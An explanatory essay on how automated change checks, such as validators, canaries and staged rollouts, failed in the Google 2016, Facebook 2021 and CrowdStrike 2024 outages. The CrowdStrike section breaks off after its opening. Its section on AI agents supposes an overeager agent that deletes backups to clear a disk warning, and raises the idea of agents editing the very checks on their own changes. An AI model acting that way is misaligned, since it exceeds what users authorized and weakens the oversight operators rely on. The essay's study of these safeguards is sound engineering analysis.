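# Automated change checks that approved the faulty change

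## Automated checks on changes, and why AI agents raise the question

Engineers at a company that runs a large computer system release new code, adjust settings, load fresh data and type commands into live machines all day long. Any alteration to a running system is a change, and changes are the usual cause of failures in such systems. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of the company's incident reports from 2010 to 2017, attributed 37% of outages to new program versions, 31% to new configuration and 2% to hardware faults. Configuration means the settings and data that control how software behaves, which people can alter without touching the code.

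Large companies therefore run automated checks on changes. A check is any automated test or review of a change, and a gate is a check that a change must pass to proceed. In several of the largest outages of the past decade, the faulty change went live despite such a check. In April 2016 Google rolled out a network configuration that its own trial step had found unsafe, and the computers it rents to customers lost contact with the internet in every region for 18 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016). In October 2021 a command that an audit tool should have blocked took Facebook and its sister services offline for about six hours. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike passed the company's automated validation and then crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

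### From edit to worldwide deployment

Suppose an engineer wants a photo service to give up sooner on a slow database, so she lowers its timeout setting from 2,000 milliseconds to 200. At Meta, she would make this change in a single shared store of settings that any service in the company can read. Two Meta engineers, Ishwari Aghav and Joe Romano, describe the store in the company's podcast episode *Configurations* (2026). If nothing delays it, a new value regularly reaches every server in five seconds or less.

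Her edit first goes through a validator, which checks the change itself against rules before deployment. The rules might require a well-formed file and a positive whole number below some ceiling, and the value 200 passes. This kind of validator catches a missing field or a stray letter, but it does not predict how a 200-millisecond wait will affect a busy database. In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about the tools that telephone and internet companies use to manage network changes, which confirm that a configuration has correct syntax and a consistent structure but not that the network will still obey its important policies afterwards. A validator also relies on someone's assumptions about what the receiving program accepts, and those assumptions can be wrong.

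Next, tests run the service with the new setting away from real users, sometimes on a copy of live traffic. The photo service passes because the test database is small and answers in 20 milliseconds. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) lists scale, the mix of hardware and the load on other services as things a test environment cannot easily reproduce. Artificial traffic helps only in part, because it can exercise most of the code and still miss many of the states that real use produces, such as half-full caches.

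A change has to reach real users at some point, and a canary limits how many by trying the change on a small part of the live system before the rest receives it. Software compares the machines that have the change with a control group that does not. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for engineers, gives an example of why this comparison matters. If a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the error rate of the whole service rises by one percentage point, which may look like ordinary noise. Separating the figures by group makes the fault plain. In Meta's short form of the procedure, a configuration change spends 10 to 15 minutes on test machines and 10 minutes in one region, and then goes to production.

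A half-hour canary can miss problems that appear only at other times of day. If the photo database answers within 150 milliseconds in the morning but needs 400 at the evening peak, a morning canary will pass the new setting. Some programs read a setting only when they start, so a canary that does not restart them tests the old value. Romano calls these settings the riskiest and the hardest to test, and Aghav's colleagues force restarts to deal with them. Comparing the canary with the control group can also mislead. If the canary machines, which give up on queries sooner, resend every failed query and overload a database that both groups share, both groups slow down and the comparison shows little difference. Google's handbook therefore recommends fixed limits alongside the comparison.

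*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that observes a change but does not act on the result. It returns PASS or FAIL, or NONE if it cannot reach a verdict. A separate rollout tool then moves the change forward or back, so a correct FAIL offers no protection until it reaches that tool.

A staged rollout follows the canary. The change is deployed to successively larger groups of machines, with a chance to stop between stages, to limit the blast radius, which is how much of the system a faulty change can harm. Staging helps only when the harm is visible before the next stage begins. Romano describes a case from Instagram in which a bad configuration change had reached four regions before engineers recognised it. They reverted it within seconds and the remaining regions never received it, though users in the four had already seen errors.

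Health monitoring continues through all these stages. KL and colleagues explain that a health check at Meta consists of a measurement, a threshold and a list of the stages where it applies. The threshold may be a fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%, or a comparison with unchanged machines, which allows for daily and weekly swings in traffic. Neither kind detects harm that nobody chose to measure. If the photo service responds to a timeout by showing a grey placeholder and recording a success, its error rate stays flat even though users cannot see their pictures. Meta gives every new service a default set of checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors, and most owners never altered them. Other faults appear only after hours of traffic, and a rollout cannot wait indefinitely because more changes are queued behind it.

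When a health check fails, most of Meta's pipelines roll the change back automatically, while some pause and call an engineer. Rollback restores a stored earlier configuration, known as the "last known good". According to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) in *Azure Front Door*, every completed rollout at Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' applications, updates this stored copy. A faulty change that passes every stage therefore becomes the new last known good. Rollback also doesn't recover data that the change deleted.

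### The two ways to be wrong

A check can let a harmful change through (a false approval, or false negative) or stop a harmless one (a false block, or false positive). Tightening a threshold usually reduces false approvals but increases false blocks. Engineers who repeatedly see a check fail without cause stop investigating, and some ask to have it removed. KL and colleagues regard false blocks as the main drawback of running health checks, and report that Meta cut its false-positive rate across all services from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. They give no matching figure for false approvals. The omission is understandable, since an engineer whose harmless change is stuck will complain the same day, whereas a false approval is noticed only when it does damage that somebody traces back to it.

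Several checks together can provide less protection than they appear to. In the photo example, the test database was idle and the canary ran on a quiet morning, so neither exposed the new setting to peak load, and the health checks had nothing to detect. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or assumption defeats several safeguards at once. The reliability of an approval depends on these shared weaknesses as well as on each check's error rate.

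### Why companies automate the decision

Google and Meta make too many changes for people to review them all. In 2018, Davidovič and Beyer reported that Google's canary system handled hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Romano now says that people and automation together make tens of thousands of changes an hour at Meta.

Meta tried having engineers do the testing, as a Meta engineer recalls in @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*. The engineer making a change applied the new setting to one machine out of, say, twelve, compared its measurements with those of the other eleven, and removed the setting if they looked worse. Engineers often did not know which services a change might break, because settings were buried in libraries that many services share. Meta's replacement tracks which services read which settings and runs those services' canary tests automatically.

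The other standard reason for automation is to reduce human error. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends automated deployment because it removes a source of mistakes and allows testing before production and automatic rollback afterwards. The argument holds for manual slips but is weaker for wrong assumptions, because automation applies them to every machine.

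In networking, changes are still validated largely by hand, according to Auge and colleagues at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom. They describe a board of reviewers that meets once to approve the plan and again to approve the test results.

### Why configuration outruns code

Machines usually have to install and start a new version of a program to run new code, but a running program can pick up a new setting at once. Companies want that speed because it lets them block an attack or switch off a broken feature without waiting for a release, and customers expect their own settings to take effect promptly.

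Configuration changes can go out far faster than new code. Tiwari and colleagues report that new code at Azure Front Door takes 2 to 3 weeks to roll out, while a customer's configuration took 5 to 10 minutes. Microsoft slowed configuration rollouts to about 45 minutes after two outages in October 2025. At Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, new software went first to employees, then to free users and then to growing shares of paying customers, with automatic reversal at any sign of trouble. Configuration skipped all of this and reached 90% of servers within seconds. Twice in late 2025, a bad configuration change took down much of the network, once for more than two hours. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare conceded that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Its follow-up *Code Orange* post, from 2026, reports that most internal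 configuration changes now go out gradually, under the same monitoring as software.

Slowing down every change is not an obvious cure, though, because fast rollout also lets engineers remove a bad setting quickly. The Instagram fault would have lasted much longer if it had been in code. Romano says Meta is even considering putting all new code behind settings, so that engineers can switch off any of it in seconds.

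### DNS and BGP

Some configuration determines whether other computers on the internet can find a company's servers. Computers reach one another by numerical addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as facebook.com into those addresses. A user's device sends the name to a resolver, often one run by an internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the name servers of the company that owns the name.

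The internet is a collection of separate networks, so data sent to an address also needs a path between them. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell its neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach through it, and routers elsewhere build their routing tables from these announcements. A network can announce the same block from several places, so that traffic takes the shortest path and can go elsewhere if one place fails. If the network withdraws its announcements for a block everywhere, outsiders have no route to those addresses, even if every machine behind them is working.

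The two systems depend on each other. Name servers have addresses too, and Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* shows that when a company stops announcing those addresses, resolvers around the world can no longer look up its names. Almost no one can then use the company's machines, even those still reachable by IP address.

### When an AI agent makes the changes

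An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools, with little step-by-step direction. AI is already straining the checks by increasing the number of changes. Aghav reports a "multifold increase" in the changes passing through Meta's deployment systems. Romano warns that if the number of changes triples and each is as risky as before, the safeguards must become three times as effective to hold incidents steady, and that each incident becomes harder to diagnose because more changes are going out at once.

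Engineers still submit many of these changes. But an agent with its own privileges can alter a database, a set of permissions and a network setting within a few minutes, with no colleague watching. An automated check is then often the only safeguard before the agent's changes take effect.

An agent can make a harmful change without being hostile. It may be mistaken, or it may take an overeager action, one that serves its task but goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to clear a warning about a full disk, and the agent might delete the backups that fill it. The command is well formed, so a validator that checks only form will pass it, and a deletion on a live machine usually has no canary stage.

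One response is to add an action reviewer, an AI model that approves or denies another agent's proposed action before it runs. Older checks are also starting to use AI. Auge and colleagues built a system in which five agents assess a network change and test it on a digital copy of the network, but a human operator gives the final approval. At Meta, canary definitions are configuration, stored with everything else, and engineers already use language models to write and edit them. Romano would like agents to manage these definitions entirely, which could let an agent change both the system and the check on it.

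The changes that caused the outages of 2016, 2021 and 2024 came from well-meaning engineers and ordinary automation, at companies with years of experience in building safeguards. How far can an operator rely on the same kinds of check when an AI agent makes the changes, if it works fast, has privileges over many systems and can try again moments after a refusal?

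## Google, April 2016: the canary failed the change and the rollout went ahead

Google Compute Engine rents virtual machines to customers, and Google announces these machines' blocks of internet addresses from several sites at once. At 14:50 Pacific time on Monday 11 April 2016, engineers removed an unused block from the network configuration and told Google's automated systems to send the new configuration across the network. They had made similar changes before without trouble. A little over four hours later, no site was announcing any Compute Engine block, and traffic from the internet could no longer reach customers' machines in any region.

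Google Cloud's incident report, published two days after the outage, traces it to two bugs in the software that manages the network's configuration. One bug emptied the configuration, and the other lost the result of the canary test on it.

### How removing one block removed them all

The engineers' deletion of the unused block had reached one of the management software's configuration files but not yet a second, so the two were briefly inconsistent. The software detected the inconsistency. It was designed to respond to this kind of problem by discarding the new configuration and keeping the current one. Instead, a previously unseen bug made it remove every Compute Engine block from the new configuration and start pushing the result to the network.

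The harmful change therefore arose inside the tool, after the engineers had made their edit. A colleague reviewing that edit would have seen the removal of one unused block and would have been right to approve it. Only a check on the tool's final output could have caught the fault. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Its guide *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a sequence that deals with this problem, in which some add-on programs may alter a request before the system accepts it, and the validators run only after all of those programs have finished.

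Small inconsistencies in data had caused large failures at Google before. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) studied 103 internal reports on network failures over two years. In one case, addresses from a decommissioned cluster of machines still appeared in the configuration and overlapped with others, so the program that plans routes between Google's data centres rejected its entire model of that network. In another, an upgrade left two records briefly out of step, and a control program wrongly treated the whole network as failed and moved several cities' traffic onto a second network, which overloaded. The paper recommends that software check more carefully any update that would take out a large part of the network. The software should keep the working state, compare the doubtful part with live measurements and correct only that part.

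In April 2016 the software already had a rule to keep the old configuration, but the code that carried out the rule had a bug. Such code runs only when something has gone wrong, so it gets little use. Govindan and colleagues make a similar argument for changing networks often, since a company that rarely makes changes will handle them with code that has rarely run.

### The verdict that did not arrive

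The network still had two safeguards against the emptied configuration, a canary at a single site and a staged rollout to the other sites.

The canary correctly identified the configuration as unsafe, but the management software failed to pass this result back to the push process, which sends configurations to the sites. The push process then treated the configuration as valid and began the staged rollout.

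The Register's *Google broke its own cloud AGAIN, with TWO software bugs* wrongly reported that the canary itself had a bug. DatacenterDynamics correctly reported that the test site had raised the alarm. If the canary had missed the fault, Google would have needed a better one, with more measurements or a longer trial. But the canary caught the fault. A better one would have produced the same result, and the software would still have lost it. A measure of the canary's accuracy would have counted 11 April as a success, even though the gate as a whole let through a change that took Compute Engine off the internet.

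Google's report doesn't specify what the push process received in place of the verdict. If it received nothing, a rule blocking any rollout without a verdict would have prevented the outage. If it received a default value or an approval left over from an earlier change, that rule would not have helped. The push process would have needed to require an approval that identified the exact configuration the canary had tested.

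### Should a missing verdict count as a pass or a stop?

A gate fails closed if it stops a change when it receives no verdict, and fails open if it lets the change through. Failing closed would have been better for Google's change, because removing an unused IP block could have waited until the next day.

Users of Amazon's deployment tool, CodeDeploy, can make a deployment depend on alarms from a separate monitoring service. According to AWS's *AlarmConfiguration*, if CodeDeploy cannot retrieve the state of those alarms, it stops the deployment unless the customer has chosen to let it proceed.

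Failing closed can also do harm, especially when something else has already broken. Kubernetes also rejects a request by default if an outside program that should check it crashes or takes too long, and its guide warns that this can block harmless requests for as long as the program is down. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* explains why Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes, has the opposite default. Suppose an operator deletes every machine in a cluster. To recover, the cluster has to add a machine, which requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper cannot run without a machine. If Gatekeeper fails closed, the cluster stays down until somebody removes the check by hand.

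Gatekeeper therefore lets requests through when it cannot be reached and relies on a later audit to find any that broke the rules. This is reasonable when a bad request does little harm before the audit, for example when a program lacks a required label. It would not have helped Google, because the outage would have happened before the audit found the faulty change.

A company can make a new configuration wait for a checker's verdict but let a return to the last known good one go ahead without it, since the outage may have broken the checker too. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Google later built to regulate changes to its data-centre networks, which includes separate emergency tools for such cases. Engineers seldom use these tools and so are more likely to hit a bug in an emergency, which is why Google regularly tests them on a smaller scale. The system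 can also block a legitimate operation indefinitely, until a person steps in.

Davidovič and Beyer write that when Google's general canary service returns NONE, rollout tools commonly treat it as a failure to contact the service, so whether the rollout passes or stops depends on the tool. Missing results can also weaken the service's later verdicts. The service learns which tests usually fail for a given program and disregards a failure that it predicted. It predicts a pass only if passes make up more than a minimum share of past results, and a NONE counts as a result but not as a pass. Suppose the minimum is 90%, and the last 100 results of a crash-rate test, all weighted equally, were 85 passes and 15 NONEs. Because only 85% were passes, the service predicts a failure and will disregard a real one, even though none of the 100 results was a failure.

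The same choice arises for action reviewers. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a reviewer that runs out of time returns a different message from one that refuses. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the agent is also told that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. A timeout isn't evidence that the action is safe, either. In a related case, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which an automated reviewer approves actions. If a session is due to start in that mode but the mode is unavailable, it starts in a manual mode that asks the user instead. This protects the user only if someone is there to answer and reads the question before agreeing.

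Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which Google engineers saw a canary fail, disregarded it and pushed a broken release. They attribute many of these cases to mistrust of complex automation, and they responded by having the service explain each verdict in plain language. A gate that blocks releases every time its monitoring briefly fails will give engineers more reason for that mistrust.

### Redundancy hid the damage

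The staged rollout should have limited the harm even without the canary result. But as each site received the emptied configuration and stopped announcing the Compute Engine blocks, traffic moved to the next-closest site that still announced them. This rerouting hides many small internet failures every week, including the effects of the rollout on 11 April.

Suppose ten sites announce the Compute Engine blocks, and the rollout stops the announcements one site at a time. After each stage, customers' traffic shifts to the remaining sites, until one site carries all of it after the ninth. If that site has enough capacity, a health check that measures the share of successful connections would read close to 100% through the ninth stage and close to zero at the tenth. The number of sites still announcing the blocks would have fallen from the first stage, but this check does not measure it.

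Redundancy removes the early warning a staged rollout needs, because the service keeps working until the spare capacity is gone. Liu and colleagues call such failures "slow wrecks" and found that Google kept having them after 2016. Most of the outages they studied happened when some limit on the speed of changes was already in force. The limit slowed the damage, but without direct protection for spare capacity, the network kept degrading until it failed.

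Two signs of trouble appeared before the configuration reached every site. At 18:14, Cloud VPN, which connects customers' networks to Google's, stopped working in the asia-east1 region. It failed early because fewer sites announced its addresses. Response times for Compute Engine were also rising because more and more users were reaching it through distant sites. Google's engineers began to investigate at the first alerts and were still looking for the cause 53 minutes later, at 19:07, when the last site received the configuration.

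Until then, Google's engineers thought the problem was local. At 19:00 Google's public status page still listed a VPN fault in one Asian region. Govindan and colleagues explain that a network of Google's size usually has several things wrong with it at once, and that operators had several times pursued the wrong anomaly before finding the real cause. In this case both anomalies were real symptoms, but neither pointed clearly to a configuration that the engineers had released more than three hours earlier.

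Reverting that configuration at any time before 19:07 would probably have spared most customers the outage, but it is less clear that the engineers should have known to do it. Liu and colleagues note that when many changes are in progress, engineers often cannot tell which one to undo, and a company that reversed all of them at every unexplained alert would get little work done.

### Reverting before anyone knew the cause

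With no site left to announce the blocks, traffic from the internet collapsed. The loss became visible at 19:08, set off dozens of alerts within seconds and passed 95% by 19:09. The engineers now knew that the problem was widespread and decided to revert the most recent network configuration changes without waiting to find the cause. Service returned at 19:27, 18 minutes after the loss passed 95%, by which time the Asian VPN had been down for 73 minutes.

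Although the outage affected all regions, customers' machines could still reach one another and open connections to the internet, and products such as App Engine and Cloud Storage kept working. But customers who had spread machines across several regions to guard against an outage lost contact with all of them at once.

After service returned, the team froze all configuration changes to the network and worked in shifts overnight. By 07:00 they were confident that a bug in the management software was to blame. If they had waited for a diagnosis before reverting, the outage might have lasted until then. Reverting first was sensible because the failure was total and the earlier configuration was known to work, so they had little to lose. The evidence was much weaker at 18:14, when one regional product was down and everything else was only slower.

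### What the fixes would have caught

By the evening of 12 April, Google had planned 14 engineering changes. Google Cloud's report names only a few, and none of those requires the push process to receive an explicit pass before it proceeds. The named measures would detect the damage by other means, so most of them could help even if a different bug kept the canary's verdict from reaching the push process.

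Semantic checks would have caught the faulty configuration earliest. A semantic check tests what a configuration means as well as whether it is well formed, and Google's would confirm that certain cloud address blocks were present. The emptied configuration contained no Compute Engine blocks, so it would have failed the check before reaching even the canary site. The check protects only the blocks on its list, which somebody has to keep up to date. It must also run on the management software's final output, and its result must not be sent back by the same route that lost the canary's result.

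Google also planned to compare its address announcements before and after each change to ensure that they were identical in size and coverage. At the canary site, this comparison would have shown every Compute Engine announcement disappearing after the removal of one unused block. But a test requiring identical announcements would also fail when engineers deliberately withdrew an announced block, so it needs some record of intended changes.

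Govindan and colleagues describe a way to supply that record. After a misplaced wildcard took hundreds of devices out of service when engineers had meant to remove two, Google began to require two lists from separate sources for any change that might have wide effects, one of devices to remove and one of devices to leave alone. If the lists conflict, the software rejects the change. A similar rule for addresses would have exposed the emptied configuration, because that configuration removed address blocks that belonged on the second list. But the 11 April incident began when the software mishandled a mismatch between two files, so a second list helps only if the code that handles conflicts works.

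A third measure, monitoring selected network paths into Compute Engine, would have shown traffic moving from site to site while customers could still connect. The engineers investigating the VPN might then have realized they were seeing part of a larger problem. But internet paths also change routinely, so the monitor would have to distinguish a steady withdrawal of routes from ordinary rerouting.

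The report's most general lesson was to monitor directly for lost capacity or redundancy, even while the system still works. In the ten-site example, an alarm set to go off when fewer than eight sites announced a block would have sounded at the third stage, while seven sites still carried traffic, though an engineer would still have had to respond in time.

Google later made this measurement a condition for changes to its data-centre networks. According to Liu and colleagues, a tool must get permission to move traffic away from most kinds of equipment before altering it, and the system refuses if too little capacity would remain. Google generally divides these networks into four independent parts, three of which can carry the load, so only one can be out of service at a time. In one incident, a tool misread a database and failed to update the configuration of some switches. A later software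 upgrade made those switches crash, and the system halted the upgrade when capacity fell below the safe level. It could do this without detecting the earlier error. The engineers who built the system reviewed the serious outages that network operations triggered from 2018 to 2022 and judged that protecting capacity had helped or would have helped in 47% of them. This is a retrospective judgement of their own system, but it covers outages with many different causes.

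The measurement can still be wrong. In one outage, the software overestimated the network's usable capacity because it ignored how traffic was divided among links of different speeds, and the gate stayed open until data was being lost. In another, an error in a floor plan led automated tools to decommission many switches that were in use. The monitoring system detected no lost traffic because the programs that sent its test messages ran on machines behind those switches and had gone offline with them.

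## Facebook, October 2021: the audit tool did not stop the command

Facebook's backbone is a private network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable that links its data centres to each other and to smaller facilities around the world. When someone opens the app, their phone connects to the nearest small facility, which fetches the feed from a data centre over the backbone. On Monday 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected all of it. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger went down worldwide for about six hours.

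Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, explained the failure the next day in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*. Facebook audits commands like the one that caused the outage to catch dangerous mistakes, but a bug in the audit tool kept it from "properly stopping the command".

Assessing capacity was ordinary work. *A Social Network Under Social Distancing*, a paper on Facebook's backbone, reports that fibre cuts, router misconfigurations and power failures happen every day on a network of this size. Engineers therefore need to know how much capacity is left to absorb the next failure. They also deliberately take equipment out of service to repair a cable or update a router, after first draining it, which means moving its traffic elsewhere. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, described the October 2021 failure more exactly in *Building Resilient Monitoring at Meta*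 (2023). The operation had drained every backbone router at once, so the traffic had nowhere to go.

### What the audit tool was for

In Facebook's own account, the harmful command came from a maintenance job, and the audit tool should have blocked it. Some retellings blame the audit instead. *Facebook, the day it disappeared* says a bug made the audit tool itself send the command, and Engineering Playbook's *Facebook / WhatsApp / Instagram — 2021 BGP outage* blames an "automated audit command". The mistake is easy to make because the command was itself meant to audit capacity, but it points to the wrong fix. If an auditing program had cut off the network, the obvious fix would be to remove its power to alter routers, which would not stop an audit tool from letting a bad command through.

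Other accounts get the cause wrong. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on software failures, lists the outage under "DNS Table Update Failure", although it did not start with a DNS update. The mistake may come from the first analyses, which, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*, concentrated on the DNS and BGP failures because outsiders could see them in public internet records. Facebook disclosed only later that the backbone had failed first.

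In its written accounts, Facebook never named the command, described the bug or explained how it had tested the tool. It also did not say whether a person or a program issued the command, or how an assessment came to drain routers. When a reporter asked about the audit tool for Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, a spokesman replied that Facebook had nothing to add to its blog post. Janardhan spoke about the outage again at @Scale (2022), an engineering conference. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, by his colleague Richard (2022), adds that the maintenance commands had changed configuration on the routers, which fits Facebook's first short statement blaming a faulty configuration change.

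The phrase "properly stopping" could describe several bugs. The tool may have classed the command as safe. It may have classed it as dangerous and then failed to block it, much as Google's software lost the canary's result in 2016. Or it may have crashed and let the command through by default. Better rules for recognising dangerous commands would help only with the first bug. Without knowing which bug it was, engineers elsewhere can't tell whether their own tools have the same weakness.

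### Checking a command

Engineers can review a configuration file and try it on one machine first, but a command takes effect as soon as it runs. The harm it does depends on both its wording and the state of the network at that moment. For example, draining a router causes an outage if the other routers can't carry its traffic, but is otherwise harmless.

A check also cannot refuse every command that removes capacity, because removing a weak part of a network can let the network carry more traffic. Meta's network between data centres consists of eight parallel planes, which normally share the traffic equally. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which seven planes can each carry 5 units of traffic and the eighth only 3. With equal shares, the network can carry only 8 × 3 = 24 units before the weak plane becomes congested. If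 engineers drain that plane, the other seven can carry 7 × 5 = 35. A check therefore has to allow this drain but block the same command on all eight planes, which would shut down the whole network.

The planes also help contain faults, since a failure or bad update in one should not spread to the others. Facebook had started dividing its backbone before the outage. Its *Building Express Backbone* describes how the company separated the traffic between its data centres from the traffic to users and gave each its own network. Such divisions help with a fault that begins in one part, but they do not protect against a command that goes to every part.

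Subraveti (2025), in *Backbone Change Management*, describes checks built for commands on a backbone that joins more than 25 data centres. Before an operation starts, a scheduler looks at which other operations and outages are under way, limits how many operations may run at once within a group of devices, and simulates whether the remaining capacity would still exceed demand. The limit is the cruder check, but it could stop a drain of every router without predicting traffic. The simulation covers combinations that a simple limit can miss. In one incident, the network lost a significant amount of traffic while two of three fibre paths were under maintenance at once.

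Both checks cover only the operations that engineers enter into the scheduler. Subraveti describes large migrations delayed by unexpected operations, and an accidental decommissioning of circuits still in use. False blocks also frustrated engineers. For example, a faulty hardware card could hold up an unrelated update to a router's access rules. The team responded by bringing all operations into the system and giving each kind of work its own health checks. The backbone now handles more than a million operations a year without major incidents, and people are involved in fewer than 0.5% of them.

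### A safety rule that acted everywhere at once

Facebook's name servers are in the small facilities that connect users to the backbone. The company had programmed the servers to withdraw their BGP announcements whenever they could not reach the data centres. This rule makes sense when a damaged cable cuts off a single facility, because users' queries then go to another that still works.

On 4 October every facility lost its connection to the data centres at the same time, so all the name servers withdrew from service even though they were still running. In this common-cause failure, the safety rule worked as designed at each site and made the outage worse.

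At about 15:40 UTC, Martinho and Strickx at Cloudflare recorded a burst of routing changes from Facebook, and within ten minutes facebook.com no longer resolved. Resolvers can hide a short failure by using stored answers, but APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* points out that Facebook let them keep its answers only briefly, so its names stopped resolving almost immediately. Apps and users then retried repeatedly, and Cloudflare's resolver engineers saw resolvers worldwide receive 30 times the usual number of queries. The big public resolvers handled the load, but *Gazing into the VOID* (Nolan, 2021) reports that some others did not, and people had widespread trouble looking up names unrelated to Facebook.

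If a server loses contact with the data centres, that alone does not show whether only its own facility is cut off or every facility is. Facebook could have let a server withdraw only while enough others were still announcing, but the servers would have needed a way to count one another without the backbone. APNIC Labs recommends the simpler precaution of having an outside company run one or two additional name servers. That would probably have spared the world's resolvers much of the flood of queries, but users still could not have loaded their feeds, because the data centres would have been unreachable.

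### Why the repair took so long

Engineers can sometimes undo a bad command in seconds if they can reach the equipment, but Facebook's engineers could not reach it because their usual access ran over the network that had just failed. Large operators keep a second route for such emergencies, called out-of-band access. Facebook had one, but acknowledged that it was also down, without explaining why. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* incorrectly assumed that Facebook had none.

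Nussbacher (2021), writing in *Facebook post-mortems* on a mailing list for network operators, asked which command could have had such an effect and whether the loss of DNS had also broken the out-of-band route. If it had, this emergency route depended on one of the systems engineers needed it to repair.

When DNS failed, many of the company's diagnostic tools failed too. Meta later wrote that the engineers handling the incident could not open any internal system, including the monitoring. They may also have struggled to reach one another. Jones and Murphy, two engineers who specialise in incidents, note in their podcast *The October 4th '21 Facebook Outage* that Facebook's staff used the company's own messaging service at work. Murphy, who was not there, expects that people could not look up the number for the emergency call and instead contacted colleagues whose phone numbers they already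 had.

So Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the company had made the routers difficult to modify even with physical access, so it took extra time to get the right people inside with permission to work on them. Murphy has heard from a source he trusts that they did not cut their way in with an angle grinder, as a popular story claimed. Facebook began announcing routes again at about 21:00 UTC, and facebook.com resolved at 21:20, five and a half hours after it had disappeared.

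Nolan connects the delay to an observation the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in the 1980s. When automation runs a system day to day, people get little practice running it by hand, but they have to do so when the automation fails.

### Switching everything back on

Facebook could not safely restore all its services at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have endangered the electrical systems and the caches that normally take most of the load off the databases. The company had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and then brings it back. Engineers used that experience to add load gradually, and the services returned without another widespread failure.

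Facebook's drills had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone. Jones and Murphy write that such gaps are common because planners rehearse disasters they can picture, such as a storm that closes an office, while large systems keep failing in ways nobody has seen before. The drills prepared Facebook well for the restart, which resembled a regional recovery, but did little to prepare it for losing every means of access.

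The monitoring systems worked badly for several hours, when engineers needed them most. Tens of thousands of engineers went to check on their services just as thousands of disconnected systems reconnected, and some monitoring systems received four to ten times their usual daily peak traffic. Each could handle a single program that sent too many requests, but not almost all programs doing so at once.

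Many people at the company then wanted to put monitoring on someone else's infrastructure so that it would survive the next outage. Meta decided against this because moving everything would have cost too much, and a small outside copy would have had unfamiliar screens and perhaps the wrong data. Instead, Meta gave its monitoring more spare capacity and planned to drop less important requests in an emergency, which can cut the load by more than half. These measures make the monitoring more robust, but they don't give engineers a way to monitor systems from outside if the whole company goes offline again.

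### One tool between a command and the network

Two security specialists criticised Facebook for letting so much depend on one tool. "No single act should have this level of consequence," Fred Cohen told Communications of the ACM, and he called the company negligent. He argued that all tools have bugs, so there should be another safeguard in case they fail. Johnny Young, formerly of IBM, said that by Facebook's own account, a hacker inside the network could bring all of it down with one router command.

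Unlike Cohen's argument, Young's warning depends on the assumption that an intruder could obtain the same privileges as the maintenance job. Facebook never disclosed what those privileges were. It also did not mention any other barrier between the command and the routers, and if there was one, it failed too. A cap on the number of drained routers, enforced by separate software, might have worked despite the bug in the audit tool.

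Network operators were more concerned with regaining access to their equipment. On their mailing list, one who signed as Baldur said that small companies connect a router on a mobile phone network to the equipment's maintenance port. This still works when the configuration is completely destroyed, he said, but he declined to guess whether it would suit a network as large as Facebook's. APNIC Labs gave similar advice on a larger scale, urging companies to keep the systems that control a service on separate equipment, routes and DNS names. It also advised having a plan to reverse every change, but such a plan is of little use if carrying it out depends on the network that the change has taken down.

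Janardhan conceded that the company's security against intruders had slowed its recovery from its own mistake. He thought the trade-off worthwhile because the security helps every day and an outage like this should be rare. That is a fair argument for locked buildings and hardened routers, but it does not explain why the out-of-band network failed at the same moment as the backbone, since that network could have been equally secure without doing so.

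### A second loop, in March 2025

Meta came close to another long outage in March 2025, again because a repair depended on the thing that had broken. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in a scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs across Meta's servers. A bug in a new version made it stop programs that should have kept running. One of these was a data store that the scheduler itself needed, so the scheduler failed too, and engineers could not use it to restore the earlier version. Meta has tools that look for circular dependencies, but they did not prevent this one.

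This time a staged rollout had confined the new version to one data centre, and engineers quickly moved users' traffic elsewhere. They then used Belljar, a set of recovery tools that can start programs without a working scheduler, to launch a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code switched off. Once this copy had restarted the programs that had stopped, the engineers reversed the change in the normal way. Meta tests Belljar continuously, much as Google tests its own emergency tools, and now makes its teams practise with it regularly.

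## CrowdStrike, July 2024: the validator and the software disagreed about the input

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that detects and blocks intruders on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update that gave Falcon new patterns to look for. The update had passed CrowdStrike's validator, but Windows machines that downloaded it crashed. CrowdStrike did not release this kind of update in stages, whereas in Meta's near miss a staged rollout kept the faulty version inside one data centre. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company withdrew the update at 05:27 UTC. The next day, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines.

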